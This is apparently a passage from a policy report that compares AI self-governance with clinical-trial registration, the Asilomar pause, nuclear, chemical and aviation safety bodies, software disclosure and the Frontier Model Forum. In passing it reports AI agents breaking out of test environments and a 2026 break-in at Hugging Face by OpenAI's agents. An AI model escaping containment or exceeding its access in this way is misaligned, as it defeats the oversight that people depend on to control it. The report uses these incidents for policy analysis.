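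According to Bhatt's *Registration of clinical trials* (2008), drug companies and researchers resisted at first, fearing that registration would be a burden and would stifle competition. The editors replied that greater public confidence would make up for these drawbacks. A stronger argument was that every company's rivals would have to disclose their plans too. A company could easily have avoided one strict journal, but it was much harder to avoid *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine* when all three announced the same rule at once. The shared rule changed the payoffs in the disclosure game by making withholding less attractive for every company, so it mattered less whether companies trusted one another.

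Some companies registered trials without giving useful information. *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) describes entries that named the drug only as "investigational drug", although US law already required the real name. The editors adopted the World Health Organization's list of 20 fields and warned that they would treat an uninformative answer as no answer. They exempted trials that only examined toxicity or how the body processes a drug. Editors could also make exceptions for exploratory studies, because registering those might slow innovation.

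Habibzadeh (2011) pointed out in *Clinical trial registration* that an editor who rejects an unregistered trial helps to keep its results hidden, even though the registration rule exists to make the results of every trial public. This is true of the individual trial, but if editors made an exception whenever the results were interesting, researchers would have little reason to register the next one.

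Many trials are still not registered in advance. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* cites a review in which the share of trials registered in advance rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. More recent studies found that 58.6% of rheumatology trials and 69% of trials from Switzerland were registered in advance.

### From 57% to 8%

The most striking evidence for registration comes from *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015), which examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. The 95% intervals (Wilson method) are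 39% to 73% and 2% to 25%, so chance is unlikely to explain the fall. Researchers had registered all the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

The journals' rule can't explain the fall either, because the fall began about five years before the rule took effect. The relevant registry was ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US government created under a 1997 law and the institute adopted early. But 18 of the 25 later trials had started before 2000, so many of the researchers probably registered their trials partway through.

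The later trials' other results are the best reason to credit registration. Twelve of the 25 trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their outcome afterwards, they might have reported a benefit in 12 to 14 trials, depending on whether those 12 include the two successful ones. That is 48% to 56%, almost the same as before 2000.

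But other things changed around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. Outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier trials, but the institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later ones and may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain. A shortage of good new drugs is a less convincing explanation, since most of the treatments had been through earlier studies. Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out a switch to tougher comparisons, because 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones used a placebo.

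They don't claim that registration caused the fall. Registration probably caused some of the fall, but nobody can say how much from 55 trials. The 8% may also be unusually low. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 of 120 very large trials, or 28%, favoured the treatment.

### Model reports have no journal

AI developers have the same temptations as drug companies, but they publish model reports on their own websites, without needing an editor's approval. They can release a model no matter what its report leaves out. To copy the 2005 rule, someone would have to control something developers need as much as medical researchers need journals, and withhold it from those who don't comply.

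Registration is also harder to police for AI. A clinical trial takes years and involves hospitals, ethics committees and often thousands of patients, so it is difficult to run one in secret and register it after seeing the results. But a developer can run an automated benchmark in an afternoon. Reed and colleagues' proposal that developers pre-register the results that would worry them should work best for slow tests with outside participants, such as experiments in which novices attempt laboratory work with a model's help. For automated tests, an independent body could withhold the questions until the developer had recorded its plan.

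### A pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining genetic material from different organisms, but they didn't know whether the results would be dangerous. Paul Berg's group at Stanford had joined DNA from a monkey virus that can cause cancer to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the new molecule into *E. coli*. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, worried about the people in the laboratory, and Berg decided not to go ahead.

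According to *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a new method made such experiments much easier in 1973. Scientists at a meeting that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge of a committee.

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would attach DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself, for example inside bacteria. The signatories admitted that the danger was potential, not demonstrated, and that worthwhile research would suffer. They also called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what to do.

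Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It probably helped that the pause covered only some experiments and everyone knew when they would reconsider it. Several of the scientists who asked for it, including Berg, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had the most exciting experiments to give up.

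### Matching the barrier to the risk

About 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. Three working groups had already made preliminary assessments of the hazards, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*. The participants never agreed on how dangerous the work was. Cohen and James Watson voted against the final document. Watson had signed the letter and then changed his mind.

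*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out a method that most participants agreed on. Most experiments could go ahead if the containment was as strong as the estimated risk required.

| Estimated risk | Type of experiment | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Combining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature | Laboratory coats, no food or smoking, prompt disinfection |
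| Low | Combining DNA from species that don't normally exchange genes, if the result is unlikely to be more harmful | No pipetting by mouth, limited access, safety cabinets for work that makes aerosols |
| Moderate | Putting unexamined DNA from mammals or birds into bacteria | Gloves, lower air pressure, bacteria that grow poorly outside the laboratory |
| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers, treatment of air and waste, rigorously tested bacteria |

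They ruled out a few experiments for the time being, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. They called all the risk levels provisional and expected to move experiments up or down as they learned more.

Using weakened bacteria was the cleverest part of the plan, because this safeguard didn't rely on people following procedures perfectly. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, developed this idea further in its July 1976 guidelines. These set four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4, and three of biological containment, EK1 to EK3. EK2 required a strain of *E. coli* of which only about one in 100 million bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required confirming the strain's safety by feeding it to animals.

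Weakened bacteria still needed walls around them. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so if a millilitre of an EK2 strain escaped, the expected number of survivors would be

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10

The scientists at Asilomar deferred any experiment with more than ten litres of bacteria that could make a harmful product. They had good reason to treat large volumes as riskier, since ten litres would leave 100,000 surviving bacteria.

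### How funding gave the rules force

The NIH made compliance with its guidelines on recombinant DNA research a condition of its grants. Congress never passed a law on this research, but the NIH funded the vast majority of it, so a biologist who ignored the guidelines could lose the money for a whole laboratory. Scientists without NIH grants followed the guidelines voluntarily. The National Library of Medicine also attributes compliance to a sense of professional duty and to biologists being used to taking guidance from NIH committees.

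Within a few years, experience suggested that the dangers of recombinant DNA experiments were minimal, and the rules became looser as the evidence improved. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated and some high schools taught them.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on AI regulation, treats Asilomar as proof that careful controls can coexist with scientific progress, since decades of research followed without a documented public health incident. That record is weaker evidence for the controls than it looks. Berg and Singer concluded that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were right, and if so, there would have been no disaster without the rules either. Asilomar is much better evidence that a field can agree on precautions before it agrees on the danger, follow them, and relax them for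 a good reason. AI developers have also relaxed their promises to pause, but mostly because their rivals kept going, not because anyone showed the danger was small.

### Who was left out

Critics in the 1970s objected that scientists had taken charge of a question that belonged to the public. They also criticised the organisers for excluding biological warfare and the genetic engineering of people from the agenda, although both worried many outsiders.

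Berg and Singer reply that they narrowed the agenda deliberately, because they had only a few days and thought it premature to debate speculative, distant uses. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, adds that journalists made up more than 10% of the participants and were free to report any disagreement. In Berg's view, the public trusted the outcome because the scientists with the most to gain from the research had raised the alarm themselves.

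The defence of the agenda is fairly convincing, since a three-day meeting that tried to settle the ethics of human genetic engineering would probably have settled nothing. The defence of the guest list is weaker, because reporters can tell the public what experts decided but don't give the public a say in the decision. Berg also acknowledges that the participants did not want to leave the rules to others, and he counts the absence of restrictive national legislation among the benefits.

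In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, demanded a say in whether recombinant DNA research could take place in their city. The dispute led to a citizens' oversight committee, according to Avi Blizovsky (2026), in *אמריקה במבחנה 7* (in Hebrew). Biologists got their safety rules quickly by keeping the group small, but had to argue about legitimacy afterwards.

### Could AI developers do the same?

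*What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (Fountain, 2026) describes an AI slowdown as the kind of collective action problem that the biologists solved, in which nobody wants to stop unless everyone does. Most people who examine this popular comparison closely find large differences between the two cases.

The fullest list is in Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ*, a column from May 2026. It mainly concerns mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules, which immune systems might be unable to fight. Scientists who had been working towards mirror life called for a halt in 2024. The column gives five conditions that made the halt hold:

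- The field agreed that the harm would be impossible to contain.
- No commercial money had flowed into the dangerous work.
- The community was small enough to coordinate.
- No country had staked its competitive position on getting there first.
- The pioneers were willing to give up their own research.

According to the column, AI meets none of them. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on advanced AI, but developers continued working on it.

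The first condition may be too strict, because the biologists of 1974 paused without agreeing on the danger. The fifth has become less clear since September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI and xAI joined Anthropic's chief executive in calling for a slowdown. El Español's *Moratorias a la ciencia* (2026) (in Spanish) welcomes this but notes that such warnings used to come from scientists and now come from technology magnates. Berg's colleagues gained trust by pausing their own experiments, whereas a chief executive who asks for rules that would also bind smaller rivals invites suspicion. None of the three companies has stopped competing.

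Money is the hardest difference to overcome between biology in 1975 and AI today. Berg and colleagues wrote in 1975 that the new techniques had no practical application yet. In 2004, Berg doubted that the Asilomar approach would work for newer controversies, partly because economic self-interest often complicates them. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* makes the same point about AI's "gold rush", arguing that scientific rivals may restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do. Firms also answer to investors, and no single public funder can cut off a leading AI developer's funding as the NIH could cut off a laboratory's.

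Biologists also had better tools. Grace notes that a new germ would probably still require gloves, quarantine and hospital care, while some of the feared consequences of AI have no familiar remedy. In 1975 biologists already had high-risk laboratories, which microbiologists had designed for highly infectious agents. Developers are still learning to build the equivalent for AI, and their AI agents have already broken out of test environments.

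Some of the biologists' method carries over to AI. Safety frameworks already match the level of safeguards to estimated risk, and developers could set a date to review those levels, as the biologists did. A narrow pause is also easier to agree on than a general one. The Mint column suggests that the reasoning behind the mirror-life halt might apply to AI that helps design organisms without human supervision. Much of that work depends on biologists, who still need grants and journals to publish in.

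## How did hazardous industries and software security set safety norms?

The biologists of 1975 are an awkward model for AI developers because they had little money at stake. Power companies, chemical makers, airlines and software firms developed shared safety norms even though they had a lot of money at stake. Their arrangements differ mainly in who checks a company's work and what happens if it falls short.

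| | What prompted the norm | Who wrote it | Who checked | What happened to violators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | Three Mile Island, 1979 | An institute that the power companies founded and paid for | The institute's staff and engineers from other companies | Bad grades in front of rival chief executives, dearer insurance, trouble with the regulator |
| Chemicals | Bhopal, 1984 | National trade associations | The companies themselves, with outside certifiers in the US from 2005 | Pressure and offers of help, with expulsion as a threat |
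| Aviation | A crash in 1974 and two more in 1996 | Government agencies, later together with airlines, manufacturers and unions | NASA analysts, the regulator and joint working groups | Leniency for people who reported honest mistakes, penalties for others |
| Software security | Years of ignored warnings | Researchers, a university response centre and software companies | Whoever found the flaw | Publication of the flaw |

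### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission called for stricter regulation and also told the power companies to set and police their own standards. The companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December, because another accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Rees's history of the change, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared risk.

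*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter by the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) worked at the time. Twenty-six companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years with a team of about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other power companies for that one inspection. The team spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks at the site and another week or two writing and reviewing the report. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to focus on ticking boxes.

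INPO then graded each site from 1 (best) to 5 and kept the grades from the public. Once a year its president took the 26 chief executives into a private room and revealed everyone's grades. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no site had received one since the late 1980s. At dinner INPO congratulated the plants with a 1, about 40% of the total.

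The nuclear industry's mutual insurer could also look at INPO's grades, though not copy them, and it charged plants with better grades less. It required companies to belong to INPO or show equivalent oversight, so a company that left risked losing its coverage. INPO could afford good inspectors because it had a budget of $99 million in 2010, about $950,000 per reactor, and it matched the industry's salaries.

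INPO gained this authority over time. According to slides from CSIS, a Washington policy institute, some members challenged INPO in its first five years, and senior executives responded with a review that gave it more power. The turning point came at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984, including employees asleep on the job. The company's response did not satisfy INPO, whose concerns prompted the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government regulator, to order a shutdown. An industry panel then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs.

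The nuclear industry's record has improved a great deal since the 1980s, with far fewer emergency shutdowns. In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), INPO reports that the median plant can now deliver more than 93% of its maximum output. But emergency shutdowns rose in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years, and INPO is struggling to halve the number of serious equipment and operating failures from the 2021 level.

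It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every US nuclear operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC tightened its own rules after 1979. Critics have also worried that the NRC relied on INPO too heavily. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining. INPO and the NRC had both inspected the plant regularly and missed the damage.

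### Chemicals after Bhopal

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canada's chemical industry launched a programme called Responsible Care the next year, and the American trade association adopted it at the end of the decade. The association needed to repair the industry's reputation, as the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Nash finds that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that citizens and government distrust.

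The American version had ten principles and six codes containing over 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes specified practices rather than results. A company had to reduce its waste continually, for example, but could arguably comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

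King and Lenox could test the programme because, from 1987, US law required factories to report how much of each toxic chemical they released. They studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies over ten years. Since a pound of arsenic is much worse than a pound of rubbing alcohol, they weighted each chemical by its danger:

plant's emissions = sum over all chemicals of (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

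A chemical's reportable quantity is the size of spill that legally requires emergency action. It is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for rubbing alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of alcohol. For each plant, King and Lenox then worked out what a typical plant of the same size and type would emit, and measured how far the plant's actual emissions were above or below that.

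Companies that joined the chemical industry's Responsible Care program polluted more than similar companies outside it, and afterwards they improved more slowly. The industry cut its weighted emissions by nearly half, but only non-members' progress sped up from 1990. King and Lenox suspect that some companies joined to hide poor performance, since outsiders could not easily tell poor performers from other members.

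The evidence that members improved more slowly is weaker than it sounds, because the gap was no longer statistically significant in a stricter analysis that allowed for lasting differences between companies. But that analysis relied only on the few companies that joined or left during the study, so it could easily have missed a real effect. King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had done no good than that it had done harm.

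Companies also chose whether to join, which could distort the comparison. If the ones with the hardest pollution problems joined, they would improve slowly whether or not the programme worked. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with a given plant. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might persuade its owner to join. The owner's plant in Louisiana would then become a member too, although nothing there had changed. Comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar non-members gives a fairer estimate of the effect of membership.

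In the version they published in 2013, which covered 3,278 plants, membership raised a plant's weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to similar non-members. Pollution at the average plant was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing about 3.6 years of progress. An earlier draft showed smaller increases, and only in some of its analyses, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Neither the draft nor the published version showed that the programme reduced pollution on average.

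On accidents, by contrast, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) estimated in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* that membership prevented 2.99 a year for every 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. A second method, which matched each member plant with a similar non-member, gave a fall of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates depend heavily on the adjustments, because before adjustment member plants had more accidents than non-members (1.59 a year per 100 plants, compared with 1.12). Still, both methods found a reduction.

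The slides *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* offer a sensible explanation. Safety often improves when senior managers pay attention to it, which costs little, and fewer accidents mean lower insurance and legal costs. Cutting pollution often means rebuilding part of a factory, and the company may gain nothing from that if the pollutant is unregulated.

The programme may also have given the companies what they most wanted, which was protection from the effects of one another's accidents. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more after a major industry crisis than before it, and that this harm decreased once the industry had set up its self-regulatory body. A programme can therefore repair an industry's reputation without reducing its pollution.

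### What certification added

*Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes how the association gradually tightened its checks. In 1992 a campaign group phoned 192 member plants with nine questions about policies they were supposed to make public, and only about one in ten answered them all. The association introduced reviews by industry peers in 1996, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations. When the campaign group repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information. From 2005 every member had to get an independent certificate and renew it every three years.

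Two studies found no clear benefit from adding third-party certification to voluntary programs. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years. Both studies could have missed a small benefit. But the certifiers checked whether a company had the right management practices, and a company can have excellent procedures for setting targets and still set easy ones.

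### Does peer pressure work by itself?

The nuclear and chemical industries both relied on chief executives to embarrass one another. Nuclear executives had grades from inspectors who had spent two weeks at each plant. Executives from leading chemical firms also pressed laggards at meetings, but for years they knew little beyond what each company reported about itself. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation probably needs penalties from "informed outsiders". They cite Rees's description of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations could call on when a member refused to cooperate.

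The comparison supports them but can't prove the point, because the industries differ in other ways, including how much companies compete. Companies can spend money on safety much more easily when their customers can't go elsewhere. Government regulation limited competition among INPO's few dozen members, while the chemical association's members, about 180 of them, competed with one another and with more than a thousand companies outside it.

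The chemical programme is a useful second test because the industry stayed the same while the checks changed. Certification brought in outside inspectors but left the goals vague and the penalties weak, and it made no measurable difference. The accident results suggest that peer pressure may be enough for a cheap measure that benefits the company anyway. For an expensive measure, somebody has to check the result and be able to penalise failure. In AI, publishing the settings used in a test is cheap, while delaying a profitable model is expensive.

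### Aviation's two systems

On 1 December 1974, the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same high ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

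The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, set up a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports in 1976 through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew describe what went wrong, and NASA's analysts remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If someone reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the FAA will generally not fine them or suspend their licence, unless the violation involved a crime or an accident.

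These reports help people discover hazards but are a poor measure of how common those hazards are. A rise in reports could mean that flying has become more dangerous, or just that more pilots want protection. The system also can't make anyone act. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Investigators found more than 15,000 cases of planes and helicopters coming close to each other around that airport in aviation data from the previous three years or so.

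The FAA and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to act on such data, after two major crashes the year before and a White House commission's call to cut the fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. Its members include airlines, manufacturers, unions and government agencies. Working groups study past accidents, estimate how much risk each fix would remove and how practical it is, and recommend the best ones. Members then adopt them voluntarily and track their progress.

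By the FAA's figures, the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. Luck can't explain everything that followed. If fatal crashes happen at random at an average rate of r a year, the chance of none in t years is

e^(−r × t)

From February 2009 to January 2025, almost 16 years, no crash of a US passenger airliner killed more than one person. If such crashes happened once every two years on average, the chance of 16 years without one would be about 0.03% (e⁻⁸), so the underlying rate must have been much lower. Four years without one would prove very little, because the chance of that at the same rate is about 14% (e⁻²).

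But we don't know how much of the improvement came from the voluntary programme. The FAA gives part of the credit to new aircraft and regulations. One of the team's first recommendations was a device that warns pilots of high ground ahead, which the FAA also made compulsory, so nobody can divide the lives it saved between the programme and the rule. Airlines outside the US also became safer in the same period.

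### How software companies came to accept deadlines

In the 1990s, researchers who told a software company about a security flaw often heard nothing back. The US government had set up the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988 to help people respond to attacks on the internet. The center passed reports on to companies but usually didn't publicize a flaw until there was a fix, so a company could delay indefinitely. Some researchers lost patience and posted the details on public mailing lists. Companies complained that this helped criminals, and in 2001 Scott Culp, a manager at Microsoft, called the practice "information anarchy".

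Publishing a software flaw exposed customers who had no way to protect themselves, but keeping it secret left them exposed to anyone else who found it. The compromise, now called coordinated disclosure, is to tell the company privately and publish after a fixed period. The CERT Coordination Center adopted a 45-day limit in 2000. In 2002, an attempt to write a common procedure through the internet's main technical standards body failed because participants thought the subject was outside its remit.

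The argument resumed after Google set up Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' products and gives each company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. In January 2015 it published a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release the fix. Microsoft protested, and the following month Google added a grace period of up to 14 days for companies with a fix on the way. By then the field had agreed on a procedure for handling reports, set out in an international standard, but the standard did not impose a single deadline and people still disagreed about how long companies should get.

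The person who found the flaw can enforce this norm without an inspector, because they know when the deadline passes and can penalize the company by publishing. The deadline applies whether or not the company has joined an agreement. Researchers needed some protection from lawsuits and prosecution, and in 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research.

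Disclosure deadlines seem to make companies fix software flaws faster. Ashish Arora and colleagues found in 2010 that disclosing a flaw made a company about two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Google reported that companies took an average of 52 days to fix the flaws its Project Zero team sent them in 2021, compared with about 80 three years earlier. Google's figures cover only flaws that one skilled team chose to look for, mostly at large companies. A fix also doesn't help customers who never install it.

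Shared names made cooperation easier. Before 1999, two security products could call the same flaw by different names, and customers couldn't tell whether they had one problem or two. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives each publicly known flaw an identifier. A companion system from 2005, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as how easily an attacker could use it and how much damage would follow. The risk to a particular customer also depends on whether anyone is using the flaw and what the software protects, but people often treat the score as a measure of that risk.

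The list the industry depends on is also fragile, because it has only one source of funding. In April 2025, the US government's contract to run it came within a day of expiring before officials extended it.

### Where AI differs

INPO could easily identify everyone who ought to belong because a company needs a licence to run a reactor in the United States. Training an AI model requires no licence, so even if the leading developers formed a group smaller than INPO, a newcomer could stay outside it and lose nothing. To prevent this, membership would have to be a condition of something developers need, such as insurance or large contracts, much as US brokers generally have to join FINRA, their industry's regulator. Software vulnerability disclosure avoids the problem because it doesn't rely on membership, which is one reason researchers have proposed similar reporting for flaws in AI models.

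AI also lacks an agreed measure of failure. The nuclear industry can count emergency shutdowns, airlines can count crashes, and chemical companies can measure their toxic waste in pounds. King and Lenox could show that Responsible Care was disappointing only because the law had made companies report their emissions, and they doubted that anyone could do a similar study in most industries. Developers' own benchmark scores are a poor substitute because they soon become obsolete. Counts of specific events might stay useful longer. If developers first agreed on what counts as an agent getting out of its test environment, each could report how often that happened and how many hours its agents had run.

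There have been few public AI accidents, and none on the scale of Bhopal. The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was serious, but it is too early to tell whether it will change the AI industry as Three Mile Island changed the nuclear industry. Three Mile Island didn't immediately kill anyone either, so an accident may not have to cause many deaths to have that effect. The aviation arithmetic is a reason not to be reassured by a few years without a major accident, especially when the models keep changing.

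The aviation industry collected reports of near misses, and AI developers could do the same. Their staff could report problems to a neutral body that removed the names and warned other companies. But pilots had a strong reason to report their mistakes, because doing so could spare them punishment by the FAA. An AI developer that faces no penalty for a near miss gains much less from leniency.

Deciding what to keep confidential is harder. INPO argues that people speak frankly to its inspectors only because outsiders won't see the results, and the aviation system relies on the same principle. If AI developers copied INPO completely, customers and researchers would learn less than they now do from a system card. Secret grades are easier to defend when a regulator and an insurer can act on them. A sensible compromise would be to publish the hazards people report but keep their names secret, as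 NASA does.

### Are these analogies chosen to suit a conclusion?

People who favour self-regulation can cite INPO, while those who want laws can cite Responsible Care's record on pollution. People can even use the same document to support different models. The slides on chemical accidents describe the oil spill commission as recommending a programme modelled on Responsible Care, but the commission's chapter discusses INPO at far greater length and bases its proposals on it.

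One remedy is to look at failures too, and the commission describes two. From 2004 the US Securities and Exchange Commission let the largest investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. The agency's chairman abandoned the programme in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electric utilities fended off regulation of toxic coal ash with a voluntary plan, and in 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. Both cases fit the view that self-regulation needs an outside check.

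Other failures show that an outside check is not enough. The FAA had ample power over Boeing but delegated much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to the company's employees. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Anyone who cites aviation as a model for AI should explain this case as well as the 83% fall in risk.

It also helps to compare the parts of an arrangement instead of whole industries. AI doesn't resemble nuclear power very closely, but we can still ask whether AI developers have an insurer that could see their grades, or a regulator that could shut them down. The oil spill commission took roughly this approach when it noted that oil companies had more varied technology than nuclear operators, more secrets to protect and more reason to worry about antitrust law, so they would need a modified version of INPO. It insisted that the new body be independent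 of the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying group, but in 2011 the industry set up its Center for Offshore Safety inside the institute.

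## Can AI developers write common standards themselves?

Like the oil industry's Center for Offshore Safety, the AI industry's main safety body has close ties to the companies it advises. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The industry uses "frontier" to describe the most capable models of the day. In the founding announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, the four companies promised to identify best practices, support safety research and build a public library of solutions. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

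### The Frontier Model Forum

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, to join, a company must be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, support outside research, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. But neither that page nor the Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes any inspections, fines or expulsion for a member that later fails to meet these requirements. Employees of member companies fill all six seats on the Forum's board.

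The Forum is also small. Its operating revenue was $3 million in the 2025 financial year, or $500,000 per member. INPO, the nuclear industry's inspection body, had about $3.8 million per member in 2010. The gap mostly reflects the difference in their work, since sending teams into power plants costs far more than writing papers. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which makes research grants with $12 million from the Forum's founders and several philanthropists. The fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which OpenAI used to evaluate o3.

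Most of the Frontier Model Forum's public work is guidance. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports up to the end of July 2026. Eight of the briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles, and the science is still at that stage. The brief on a shared threshold for biological weapons is among the more concrete. Another, from March 2025, sorts the results of biological tests into what developers should tell the public, what they should share only with trusted experts, and what they should keep private. The Forum's report on third-party assessments distinguishes assessors who check whether a developer's own tests support its conclusions from those who apply independent methods. Readers of model reports would benefit if developers always said which kind they had hired. In November 2026, in an attempt to create a shared vocabulary, the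 Forum added a draft scale for rating how serious a failure of a model's safeguards is, which it described in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

The members also exchange information privately. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempts to steal or tamper with them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm. By February 2026 they had shared security flaws, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The update gives no numbers and no example of a flaw that a company fixed as a result, so outsiders can't check how much the sharing has helped. Sharing is probably still worthwhile, because one jailbreak often works on several companies' models. The Forum plans to try the arrangement with frontier developers that aren't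 members.

Regulators benefit much less from this. The Frontier Model Forum stated in its slides for a May 2026 government workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting", and advised against designing information-sharing schemes that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report. There is a good reason to keep information sharing separate from mandatory reporting, as with pilots' reports to NASA, but NASA publishes the hazards it learns about.

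### Wider groups

The Partnership on AI tried a more inclusive approach. Large technology companies founded it in 2016, but its members also include charities, universities and news organisations. In October 2023 it published the first version of its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. Developers select their type of model and release, and get a matching list of recommended practices. For the most capable models, the Partnership advised developers to start with staged releases and restricted access, and to consider open release only once they were confident in the safeguards.

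This partly met Percy Liang's 2022 call for wider participation. It also addressed the differences between open-weight and closed models, which the 2022 joint statement had barely covered. Developers could still ignore it without penalty.

The Appia Foundation plans to write open specifications for assurance, which means checking claims about an AI system and giving other people grounds to believe them. If anyone can use the specifications, a small auditor or start-up could work to the same rules without joining a group of large developers. That would address a common complaint about industry standards, but someone would still have to persuade the large developers to use the specifications.

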